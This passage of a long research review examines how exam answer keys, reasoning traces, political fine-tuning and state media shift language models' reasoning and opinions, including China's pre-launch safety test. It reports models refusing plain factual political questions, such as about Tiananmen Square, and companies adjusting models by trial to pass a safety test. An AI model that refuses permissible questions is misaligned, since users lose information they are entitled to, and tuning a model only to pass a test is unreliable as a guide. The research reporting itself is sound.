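Some of the scores Hou and colleagues report are too low to measure reasoning. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing gives about 10 per cent. After training on one Qwen3-14B attempt per problem, the student model scored 1.1 per cent. It had probably started giving answers in a form the marking program didn't recognise.

Across all twelve tests, the model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 43.8 and this student averaged 34.9. Without MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, on which the student scored 0.8 per cent, the averages are 44.7 and 41.7, so the gap falls from nearly nine points to three.

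The benefit of reinforcement learning looks inflated for the same reason. The training raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU-Pro score from 9.2 to 45.7 per cent. But when Ren and colleagues tested the model without this training on a sample of the same exam, using different instructions, it scored 34.8 per cent. Most of the gain may therefore have come from learning to answer in the expected form.

Learning an answer format can raise a model's score without improving its judgment. In these tests, a model could also score lower because it stopped using the required format, even if it reasoned as well as before. An experimenter who trains a model on ethics answer keys should therefore read a sample of its answers before concluding that its judgment has improved or declined.

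### Rare methods and approved ones

Hou and colleagues think that more attempts helped because they included a wider range of methods. They had a model label the method used in each attempt, which produced a list of 138, such as proof by contradiction, symmetry and unit conversion. A few were very common and most were rare. The data copied from the reinforcement-trained model covered 101 methods with one attempt per problem and 132 with eight. Part of this increase came simply from having more data, because they counted a method as covered once it had appeared 100 times.

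The researchers also trained a student without the attempts that used rare methods. On MMLU-Pro, this student used a rare method in 40 of its correct answers, compared with 108 for a student trained on the full range. So students pick up unusual methods from examples and use them in other subjects. The researchers don't report how much the missing methods lowered the student's overall score, so this doesn't establish that the variety of methods explains the transfer.

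A mathematical model in the same paper shows how it could. Each question has $K$ correct answers, each reached by its own method, and the training data for fine-tuning mostly use one of them. The test then presents versions of the question in which only one method works. For a method whose share of the training data is $p$, the theorem gives

$$p\ge\frac{1}{\log K}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{error}=O(K^{-3}),\qquad p\le\frac{1}{K}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{error}\ge\tfrac12$$

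The fine-tuned model almost always succeeds with common methods and fails at least half the time with very rare ones. For $K = 100$, the thresholds for "common" and "very rare" would be about 22 per cent and 1 per cent, although the result strictly applies only to very large $K$. Reinforcement learning does well whichever method the test requires, because its reward is the total probability of all the correct answers and so favours no method. The theorem covers a one-layer network after a single update, and assumes the network starts out equally likely to use each method. A real model is already more likely to use some methods than others, so reinforcement learning could reinforce the most likely one and neglect the rest.

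A published answer key is usually extremely narrow data, since it gives one worked solution per question. In mathematics, a developer can fix this by collecting other solutions and checking that they reach the same number. In politics and ethics, the key may also determine which considerations count. The textbook's verdict on the villagers is based on rights, duties and lawful channels. One could instead compare the harm done by the blockade with that done by the sale, or consider whether the officials had the authority to approve the sale.

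A model rewarded for matching the answer key could try all of these routes, but training would reinforce only the attempts that ended in "disorderly participation". The model could then learn many ways of arguing for one conclusion. The experiments on mathematics can't show whether that would help with a new political question, because sound methods in mathematics all lead to the same answer.

### From economics problems to strategic games

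Some evidence suggests that training on textbook-style problems can help outside mathematics and science. In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,100 hand-picked economics problems, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model improved on other economics questions and played more rationally in games against other players.

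This transfer to strategic games is more interesting than a higher score on another exam, because the best move in a game depends on what someone else will do. It is still fairly close to the training, since economics includes game theory, and strategic games, like economics problems, have stated options and payoffs. The villagers also have to predict how officials will respond to a blockade, but nobody has told them the payoffs, and they have to decide what they are willing to risk.

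### Tests that are also exams

Most tests researchers use to measure transfer are themselves exams. AIME is a school competition, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests. Hou and colleagues' twelve tests include questions from science exams and a Chinese collection covering many academic subjects. When a model trained on mathematics is tested on another subject, the content is new, but the questions are still complete and have fixed answers.

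Better exam technique could explain some of the gains, as in the Indian trial of bonuses for teachers. A model can learn to eliminate options, check its arithmetic and give its final answer as a single letter, and these habits would raise its scores in many subjects.

The case for long traces is weaker on the less exam-like tests in the study by Ren and colleagues. Training on plain write-ups led to better results on precise instructions and open-ended requests, while training on the traces made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. None of the tests measures how well a model does paid work, or whether it would change its advice after learning something new about Mr Ahmed. The gains in science and programming are good evidence that models can learn more than a template from worked reasoning, but they come from problems where someone had already decided what the question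 was and which facts mattered.

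## Whether trained political positions spread to other topics

Habits of reasoning can carry over from mathematics to science, and opinions may carry over in a similar way. A model might learn from an exam key that villagers who block a road are disorderly. It might then give that verdict only on similar questions, or it might also become more likely to side with the authorities in a hospital or a school, settings the key doesn't cover.

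### Two hundred questions about economics

For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Robert Graham, Edward Stevinson and Yariv Barsheshat fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without a reasoning trace, on answers written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Claude gave a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 technical economics questions. For example, on what a government should tax, the right-leaning answer is that taxes on capital and profits do the most economic damage. The left-leaning answer is that the government should tax capital gains and wealth because they are concentrated among the rich, and the balanced answer discusses efficiency, fairness and the cost of collection. All the answers are in dry academic prose, and Claude was told to avoid parties, politicians and culture-war subjects.

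The researchers trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and then asked the copies about other subjects. An untrained GPT-4.1 judged each response on a scale from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). For each question, the shift is

$$\text{shift}=\bar{s}_{\text{after}}-\bar{s}_{\text{before}}$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{after}}$ is the fine-tuned model's average score over several answers to the question, and $\bar{s}_{\text{before}}$ is the average for the same model before training. Breadth is the range of topics on which the average shift clearly differs from zero.

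A model can also pick up a slant from examples in its prompt. To measure this, the researchers showed the untrained model five of the training questions with their answers and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. Amplification is the shift from training minus the shift from these examples.

For example, on criminal justice, the untrained model's answers averaged 0.65. Training on right-leaning economics lowered the average by 0.31, to about 0.34. Putting five right-leaning examples in the prompt instead raised it by 0.11, a shift to the left. Amplification is the change from training minus the change from the examples, so here it was −0.31 − 0.11 = −0.42. With left-leaning answers, training raised the average by 0.18 and the examples raised it by 0.19, so amplification was close to zero.

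Graham and colleagues suggest that developers could put a few examples in a prompt to predict, with little compute, which direction training will push a model. This works for the left-leaning answers but much less well for the right-leaning ones, which had little effect in the prompt on most topics and a clear effect in the wrong direction on criminal justice.

### How far the shifts reached

The table gives the average shift on some of the topics. Negative numbers are movements to the right.

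| Topic | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Everyday shopping preferences | −0.18 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
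| Leisure | −0.05 | +0.13 | +0.01 |
| Hobbies and games (control) | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

The shifts extended well beyond economics, but not to every topic. Answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious hardly changed, so the training had not pushed every score in one direction. The models' accuracy on school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of its original level.

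Training on the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right on all ten political topics. Graham and colleagues infer that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications. But the shift also brought the model closer to neutral, from an average of about 0.58 to about 0.53 on the judge's scale, where 0.5 is neutral. The model may instead have carried a habit of weighing both sides into subjects that the training never covered.

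Rewriting the same arguments in an ordinary chat style reduced the average shift across the ten political topics from −0.20 to −0.13 for the right-leaning answers and from +0.20 to +0.16 for the left-leaning ones. An answer key written in a strongly official voice might therefore spread its positions further than a plainly worded one with the same conclusions.

The effect also appeared when GPT-4.1 was trained on questions and answers published by think tanks instead of synthetic answers. The average shift was −0.07 after training on 147 examples from right-leaning organisations and +0.11 after training on 92 from left-leaning ones. This is a weaker test of spread, because the texts were openly political and the left-leaning set included some questions on criminal justice, one of the test topics.

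### Scores that do not depend on a judge

A GPT-4.1 judge scoring GPT-4.1's answers could share the model's blind spots. Three other models from different families rescored the answers and nearly always agreed on the direction of a shift, but they agreed less on its size. The average shifts were −0.14 and +0.24 when GPT-4o scored the answers, and −0.21 and +0.15 when Claude Sonnet 5 did, so we can't tell from these scores whether right-leaning or left-leaning training has the larger effect.

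The researchers also wrote 159 questions with one left-leaning and one right-leaning option, so scoring the answers required no judge. The model chose the left-leaning option 70 per cent of the time before this training, 42 per cent after training on right-leaning economics, 59 per cent after balanced economics and 86 per cent after left-leaning economics.

Reversing the order of the options changed the right-trained model's usual choice on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 18 per cent for the untrained model and 4 per cent for the left-trained one. The right-trained model had moved to the right on average, but its choices on many questions depended partly on the order of the options, which would not happen if it had firm conservative views.

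Its scores for extreme views also need careful interpretation. One set of 85 prompts probed hard-right positions such as race science and antisemitism. On a scale from 0 to 1 for extremity, the untrained model scored 0.09, while the models trained on right-leaning and balanced economics both scored 0.28. In a rerun with more answers to each prompt, the right-trained model scored 0.40, the balanced-trained model 0.29 and the untrained model 0.14. On a similar set of hard-left prompts, the right-trained model scored 0.31, not far below the left-trained model's 0.37.

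Part of the explanation may be the scoring, which measures how firmly a model pushes back. A neutral answer or an unexplained refusal scores 0.4 to 0.6, so a model that has learned to answer everything in detached academic prose would score higher without endorsing anything. But some answers did endorse a position. When asked what it thought about Black people, the right-trained model attributed remaining disparities mainly to acquired skills and preferences and discounted discrimination.

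### A weaker effect in another model

The average shifts were much smaller on Gemma-3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Gemma shifted by −0.04 after training on right-leaning economics answers and +0.09 after left-leaning ones. Balanced answers shifted it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did. On the two-option questions, the results followed the expected order. Gemma chose the left-leaning option 38.6 per cent of the time before this training, 20.7 per cent after right-leaning training, 32.1 per cent after balanced training and 45.5 per cent after left-leaning training.

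Gemma's test also had questions on Chinese politics, where the shifts were only −0.05 and +0.01. A slant that spreads easily between American political topics may do little to predict how the positions in a Chinese exam's answer key would spread. The official position in such an exam can combine suspicion of free markets with respect for authority, which the left–right scale places at opposite ends.

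Graham and colleagues repeated the GPT-4.1 training with 200 ordinary questions about programming and everyday tasks added to the 200 on economics. The right-leaning shift shrank almost to zero (−0.02) and remained statistically significant only for the environment and science. The left-leaning shift shrank by half, to +0.10, and remained significant on all ten political topics. Graham and colleagues suggest that dilution weakened the right-leaning training more because that training works against GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left.

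Politics questions appear to be a small part of public exam collections, so a developer who trained on a whole collection would dilute them far more than this experiment did. But the collection might also contain thousands of political questions, compared with 200 in this experiment, and the mixing result doesn't show whether the greater dilution or the larger number would matter more.

### Trying to confine a position to its topic

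Diluting the training data weakens the trained position as well as its spread to other topics. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the spread while keeping the position. They used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer.

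For each of six topics, researchers trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of a model and ran both on the same text. They compared the activity of individual neurons, the small units inside the model's layers. About 4.35 per cent of neurons differed strongly in activity between the copies on all six topics, and the researchers classed these as general political neurons. About another 0.65 per cent differed strongly only on particular topics.

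To check that these neurons affect a model's answers, the researchers copied their activity from a right-leaning model into an untrained one. Activity from the general neurons moved answers to the right across topics, while activity from the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on their own topic.

The researchers then froze the general neurons and trained the rest of the model on right-leaning answers. They measured the spread from a training topic $j$ to the other five topics as

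$$R_j=\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(S_i-S_i^{\text{before}}\right)^2}$$

where $S_i$ is the model's stance on topic $i$, from −1 for left to 1 for right. If every other topic moved by 0.4, $R_j$ would be 0.4.

When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on crime, freezing the general neurons cut the spread to other topics from 0.85 to 0.43, while the model still moved to the right on crime itself. Freezing the same number of random neurons did not help. When the model was trained on science, freezing the general neurons cut the spread only from 0.55 to 0.51. Averaged over the six training topics, the spread fell from 0.63 to 0.42, or by about a third. The paper gives the reduction as 20 per cent, which seems to refer to the drop of about 0.2 points.

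The experiment gives good evidence that different political topics share some of the same components inside a model, but weaker evidence that the general neurons are specifically political. If nearly all of the most affected neurons are the same for every topic, the method may partly find neurons that respond to any change in how a model writes. The topics also overlap. One question in the crime set asks whether the justice system treats Black people less fairly, so training on crime already teaches the model an answer about race. The model that judged the answers had to label each one left or right, with no neutral option.

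In principle, a developer could use this method to train a model on a politics answer key while keeping its answers on other topics from changing. But finding the neurons requires both left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the training answers, and an answer key supplies only one.

### Training on news that a government wrote

Government news is closer to the official conclusions in a politics exam than American opinion is. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three versions of Meta's Llama 2 13B additional training on Chinese text: one on news that the government had scripted, another on other state-controlled news about the same subjects on the same dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave each version standard training in English as an assistant.

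After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model's answers about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Training on unscripted state news or web pages also made answers more favourable, but less so. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it is. The one trained on unscripted state news called it a hybrid. The one trained on scripted news rejected the description and referred to the country's "people's democracy".

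Because the two kinds of news covered the same events, the comparison suggests that the government's wording and framing themselves affected the model's answers. The 80 per cent figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. The test covered only Chinese politics, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers also became more favourable to governments in general or changed on economic questions. Waight and colleagues do report that training on Chinese text changed answers in other languages, most of all in those with similar writing systems.

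A developer may use such text without choosing to. In a large public collection of web text, the researchers matched 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese portion, to scripted or officially selected news. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would miss most of them. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, state media makes up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. A model may therefore lean towards an official conclusion before it sees an exam question, so an experiment on exam keys would need to measure its position first.

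### Conclusions with and without reasons

The economics answers in Graham and colleagues' study were short arguments, so they were more like the explanations in a practice paper than a list of correct answer letters. Two smaller studies used only conclusions as training data and had different results.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained the very small model Llama-3.2-1B to choose each answer letter on American opinion surveys as often as the public did. Training on one topic brought the model closer to public opinion on nearly all the others. The gains were largest on related topics, such as trust in institutions after training on politics. Some of this improvement may have nothing to do with opinions, because the untrained model was too confident. Just spreading its probability more evenly over the options reduced its average distance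 from public opinion from 0.22 to 0.17.

Jo asked a model trained on all the topics to answer eight questions in its own words, including questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare. Its responses looked no different from those it gave before training. This is the best evidence in these studies that training on answer letters alone might change only which letters the model chooses. The evidence is limited because Jo compared the responses by eye and the training target was the whole range of public opinion, not one side's position.

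In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, to name a favourite sports team. One version learned 99 teams from the American South, and the other learned 98 teams from coastal states. Both versions changed their answers to political questions in much the same way, becoming more supportive of gun rights and abortion. Terry had expected the southern version to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

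Neither version could reliably defend its new answers. The southern version sometimes rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9. Its explanations included claims that it did not support gay marriage, that it had meant to answer 9, and that marriage equality is a basic human right. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions at all, or made them less coherent.

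Graham and colleagues tried a similar idea and got a much more orderly result. They trained GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about music, with answers that favoured either country or styles such as hip-hop and usually gave a brief reason. Training on the country answers moved the model to the right by an average of 0.22 on the ten political topics, and training on the others moved it to the left by 0.15. The reasons may have helped the model infer what kind of person would give such answers. But the experiments also used different models, and musical taste may be a stronger sign of politics than a favourite team.

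A cleaner comparison would train three copies of a model on the same 200 economics questions, one with only the conclusions, one with the conclusions and reasons, and one with full reasoning traces. If training on reasons makes a model extend a position to new topics, then the explanations that make exam material useful for teaching reasoning would also be the part most likely to spread the official view.

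### What an exam setting might change

Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on plain questions and answers, with no message explaining whose perspective each answer gave. Nothing in the examples limited the right-leaning economic answers to a particular context. Exam questions, however, often contain signs of their context, such as lettered options or the words "according to the textbook", so a model might give the official answer only to questions that look like exam questions.

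Jo's result fits this possibility, because the new opinions appeared in multiple-choice answers but not in conversation. Developers can also remove the signal, as Su and colleagues did when they deleted the options from their exam questions.

An experimenter could test this by training one copy of a model on politics questions with their exam wording and another copy on the same questions without it. Both copies would then advise the villagers about the land sale and Mr Ahmed's son about his problem, which has nothing to do with politics. If the copy trained with the exam wording gave the same advice as before training, and the other copy sided with the authorities more often than before, the exam wording would have kept the official conclusion from spreading to other topics.

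## Political exams for released models in China

Outsiders who study a released model can't choose its training data, unlike experimenters who fine-tune their own models, and can usually only ask it questions. In China, models already have to answer political questions in public benchmarks made from real exam papers and in a test that companies have to pass before they launch a chatbot.

### Benchmarks made from exam papers

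Chinese developers often report their models' scores on two benchmarks, C-Eval and CMMLU. *C-EVAL*, by Huang, Bai and colleagues, describes 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, taken mainly from mock exams. The subjects include school politics at two levels, Marxism, Mao Zedong Thought, and "ideological and moral cultivation", a compulsory university course. These five account for 1,066 questions, just under 8 per cent of the total. CMMLU has about 11,500 questions on 67 topics, according to *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024). One section covers security, including China's national security law and what it requires of ordinary citizens.

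The China Media Project quotes a test question about "the only source of Hong Kong's high degree of autonomy". The correct answer is "Central Government authorization", a position Beijing has emphasised since 2014.

Other political items have answers that anyone could accept. One item from a mock civil service exam in Hebei contains the argument that everyone under Beijing's jurisdiction is Chinese, the Taiwanese are not under Beijing's jurisdiction, and therefore the Taiwanese are not Chinese. The candidate has to pick another argument with the same flaw. The argument is invalid because its first premise covers only people under Beijing's jurisdiction. But an invalid argument can have a true conclusion, so a candidate can get full marks without taking a position on Taiwan.

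### Knowing the answer without endorsing it

C-Eval tested several models in 2023. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models had seen five sample questions and wrote no reasoning. GPT-4 and ChatGPT are American, and the other two are Chinese.

| Subject | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | MiniMax | ChatGLM-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marxism | 81.6 | 71.5 | 74.3 | 40.2 |
| Mao Zedong Thought | 79.5 | 60.7 | 73.5 | 46.6 |
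| Ideological and moral cultivation | 77.3 | 66.9 | 77.3 | 48.3 |
| High-school politics | 77.8 | 52.3 | 46.6 | 25.0 |
| Middle-school politics | 87.1 | 74.1 | 66.3 | 41.5 |
| All 52 subjects | 68.7 | 54.4 | 49.0 | 34.5 |

ChatGPT beat ChatGLM-6B, a small model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu, in every political subject. ChatGLM-6B did no better than guessing in high-school politics. MiniMax, a fairer comparison, scored lower than ChatGPT overall but higher in the three university subjects, so more Chinese training text probably helped.

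OpenAI had no obvious reason to train its models to endorse Mao Zedong Thought, yet GPT-4 got about four in five of those questions right. It could have learned the official conclusions from Chinese web pages. In the terms used earlier for students, GPT-4 knew the conclusions and performed them when examined. A high score, whether from GPT-4 or a Chinese model, is not evidence that the model held them.

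GPT-4, an American model, could also argue for the official answers. C-Eval has 260 sample questions with explanations, including questions on Marxism. GPT-4 drafted these explanations from the known answers, making them reverse traces, and the researchers then revised them.

MiniMax's online service withdrew any response containing a potentially sensitive phrase, such as a politician's name, so the researchers could score the model's letter answers in politics but not its step-by-step explanations.

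Models now score much higher. LLM Stats' *C-Eval* lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus at 93.3 per cent and Kimi K2 Base, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 92.5. The latter is a base model, so its score suggests that a model can learn most of the expected answers before any safety training.

It is unclear how much these benchmarks influence developers. They are not legally binding. The China Media Project cites a Chinese forum where people claim that C-Eval is easy to cheat on and that companies rely on private tests instead. C-Eval's makers keep most of the answers secret, but a developer could still train on similar mock exams.

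### The test before launch

The pre-launch test has more force. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, describes three question banks that must be updated at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test the content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of listed risks |
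| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90 per cent rule is in the main text of the standard, but the refusal thresholds appear only in an appendix of reference methods. Some news reports merged the question banks and described 2,000 questions that a model must refuse.

The standard lists 31 risks, many of them not political, such as gender discrimination, leaking trade secrets and violating privacy. Eight are violations of "socialist core values". These include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining social stability, but also promoting terrorism or pornography. The content bank must have at least 50 questions on each of these eight, so they could make up as little as a fifth of it.

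The questions that a model should not refuse cover China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company can't pass by making its model decline everything about China. If the villagers from the earlier example asked how to keep their roadblock going, a company might class the question as a threat to social stability and want the model to refuse. But a question about how to complain about the land sale would concern China's political system, and the model would probably have to answer it without harming the national image.

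Unlike a politics exam, this test has no answer key listing the points an answer should make. A model can pass by avoiding the listed risks, so a dry account of complaint procedures might do as well as praise for the Party. The test may therefore reward caution more than reaching the official conclusion.

### Agencies that prepare companies for the test

Woo (2025) reported on the test for the Wall Street Journal in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*. In a passage quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), the newspaper describes a "cottage industry" of agencies that help companies pass, and compares their work to preparation for the SAT, an American college admission test. Its sources are unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, the Financial Times spoke in 2024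 to staff at groups that help companies through the process.

This is washback on developers, though neither account explains what the agencies do to a model. They might write practice questions, supply training examples or mostly help with paperwork. In *Communist AI?*, Davies relays one company's account that its model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after "guessing and adjusting". The company seems to have been learning what examiners like more than following a published rule.

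The standard encourages teaching to the test. One measure it suggests is building a bank of risky questions, using it to optimise the model, and then testing the model again. Training and retesting on the same questions can inflate scores, as it does in schools, though the monthly updates should limit this. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, whose models are tested under the standard, also helped draft it.

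To pass the content test, a company has to change the model or what it learns from. Adding a filter isn't enough, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing. The standard also requires companies to filter all training data and reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", so it affects a model's pretraining text as well as its later training.

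The test may also do some good. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, which excerpts the Wall Street Journal article, says outside researchers found that Chinese chatbots are often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and a lower chance of steering people towards self-harm.

### How Chinese and Western models differ

The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 sensitive political questions to four Chinese and five Western models. They found that the Chinese models refused or distorted the questions far more than the Western ones did (*Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions Far More*, 2026).

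A model may refuse a request about China because it is cautious about politics in general, so researchers need a comparison to show that China is the reason. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 newer models with 50 claims that are critical of China but factually grounded, such as that Uyghurs in Xinjiang have faced mass detention. Ten of the models treated these claims much like any other political topic, and their compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the claims about China (83 per cent) than with harmless requests (70 per cent). The researchers attribute part of the low compliance of models from the two Chinese companies tested to political censorship.

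*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examined how refusals vary with wording. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as the questions became more provocative. The Chinese models refused however the researchers framed the question, even when it was just "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" That looks like template-matching, because the topic alone determines the response. The study also shows that small samples can mislead. With eight questions, some models seemed to censor Western events more than Chinese ones, but the pattern disappeared with 32.

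A model's answers can also depend on where it is hosted. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics. R1's answers differed clearly from the other models' answers, but the version hosted on Amazon's cloud service showed no clear difference. On 100 questions about American politics, neither version stood out. Amazon's version may have different instructions or filters, but the audit can't show which.

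*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models trained on its outputs. A filter on DeepSeek's website could not do that directly, so hosting does not explain all of the censorship. A developer who trains a model on R1's mathematics outputs might therefore also pass on some of R1's political behavior.

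Models also change between releases. When asked about China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea, DeepSeek's original R1 answered in detail, with a slight official slant, according to Global Voices (2025). An update released a few months later gave less information and defended China's position much more firmly. This single example is weak evidence, but *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) also describes a move away from refusal, in models that handle images. An audit that counted only refusals would miss such a change.

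### The language of the question

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, six of the eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, tested how language affects models' answers to questions that were not obviously political. They took 1,200 stories from Chinese-language news, removed the names, places and dates, and turned each into an open question, such as how layoffs affect society. They put every question to R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in three written forms. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o labelled as containing Chinese state propaganda or anti-American sentiment.

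| Language | R1, propaganda | o3-mini-high, propaganda | R1, anti-American | o3-mini-high, anti-American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 4.83% | 5.00% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 1.58% | 2.42% | 0% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.42% | 0% |

Propaganda depended more on the language of the answer than on which company made the model. R1 gave 82 answers labelled as propaganda in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and one in English. The American model showed nearly the same pattern, which suggests that both models learned official phrasing from Chinese text. Only R1 gave anti-American answers, so these probably result from something specific to DeepSeek's training.

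GPT-4o's labels are rough. An answer counted as propaganda if it showed even a weak sign on any of five scales, and one person checked only small samples of the labels.

Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. It adds that Meta's independent Oversight Board found leading American models more than twice as likely to refuse requests to criticise governments in countries that restrict political speech. So American models can show some of the same behaviour without having to pass China's test.

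### The missing comparison with reasoning traces

A brief search found no audit that measures how often a Chinese model's reasoning trace disagrees with its final answer about politics. The closest work is by Huang, Lin and colleagues, who remark that R1's reasoning, especially in Chinese, sometimes seems to include reminders to favour positive Chinese examples. However, they labelled only the answers, and they recommend that others study the traces.

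Comparing the trace with the answer could show where the official conclusion entered. If a trace about the roadblock discussed the ignored complaints but the answer left them out, the model would have processed those facts and then filtered them out. If the trace started from the textbook's verdict, the official conclusion would have entered earlier. Researchers would still need to edit the trace to test whether it affected the answer.

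### Changing the official line inside Qwen

Researchers can also look inside a model whose parameters are public. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both read the same text. Their method breaks this activity down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. It then rebuilds each model's activity from those features:

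$$\hat{x}^{Q}=\sum_{i\in I_Q\cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^{Q},\qquad \hat{x}^{L}=\sum_{i\in I_L\cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^{L}$$

$\hat{x}^{Q}$ and $\hat{x}^{L}$ are the rebuilt activity of Qwen and Llama, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the direction that represents it in each model. Both models can use the shared features $I_S$, but only Qwen can use $I_Q$ and only Llama can use $I_L$. Training makes the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the real activity, which tends to put anything found only in Qwen into $I_Q$.

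One of the Qwen features seemed to concern alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. To test it, the researchers added or subtracted a multiple of the feature's direction in Qwen's activations while the model was answering. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote something like propaganda when they added the direction and gave a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. Across 30 prompts, adding the direction raised another model's ratings of how closely the answers followed the Party's narratives, and subtracting it lowered them, while the answers stayed coherent. The same adjustment had almost no effect on Llama.

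The more truthful answer suggests that Qwen had already learned the facts, so gaps left by filtered training data don't fully explain its refusal, at least on this topic. Turning the feature up also made Qwen mention the Party in answers about other countries, so the feature is not a general tendency to write propaganda.

The broad feature appeared every time the researchers repeated the analysis, while narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only some runs. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and turning it up changed a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. A model can evidently learn a country's preferred narrative without a government test.

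Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and present this as a replication in a separate Chinese model. The replication is weak because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, and the feature may have come from there. The researchers make no claim about how any of the features originated.

### One answer, several possible causes

Suppose a Chinese model tells an ordinary user that Hong Kong's autonomy comes only from the central government. The model could have learned this from an exam key like the one in C-Eval, from state news or a textbook during pretraining, or from examples written to meet the safety standard. The company might also have put it in the instructions the model receives with every question. These sources would all use nearly the same words because they follow the same official position.

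Comparing Chinese and Western models doesn't separate the causes, because the two groups differ in all of them. Comparing languages doesn't separate them either, because Chinese prompts could elicit what a model learned from Chinese news, Chinese exam keys or safety examples written in Chinese. The internal feature in Qwen shows how the model produces the official line, but not which documents it learned the line from. Controlled fine-tuning on government news has shown that such text is enough to shift a model's answers, but not how much of a released model's slant comes from it.

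Safety training and filters are much more likely than exam training to explain why a model refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square. An exam key always supplies an answer, so a model is unlikely to learn from one that it should decline a question. Refusals are the most visible difference between Chinese and Western models, but they therefore reveal less about exam training than the other differences do.

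Auditors could look for the influence of exams in subjects that are often examined but not politically sensitive. For example, they could ask models in Chinese, without mentioning an exam, what Laozi meant by knowing the world without leaving the house. If Chinese models usually replied that he denied the decisive role of practice, legal compliance would be an unlikely cause. But the models could as easily have learned that answer from textbooks in their pretraining data as from an exam key.

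## Tests that separate judgment from a correct answer

Researchers have tried to distinguish judgment from memory and from reliance on clues in the wording of the answer options. They have altered exam questions, graded models' reasoning as well as their answers, and given models tasks that have no answer key.

### Rewording the options

Researchers often score a language model on multiple-choice questions without having it write anything. They calculate how probable the model finds the text of each option after the question, and count the most probable option as its answer:

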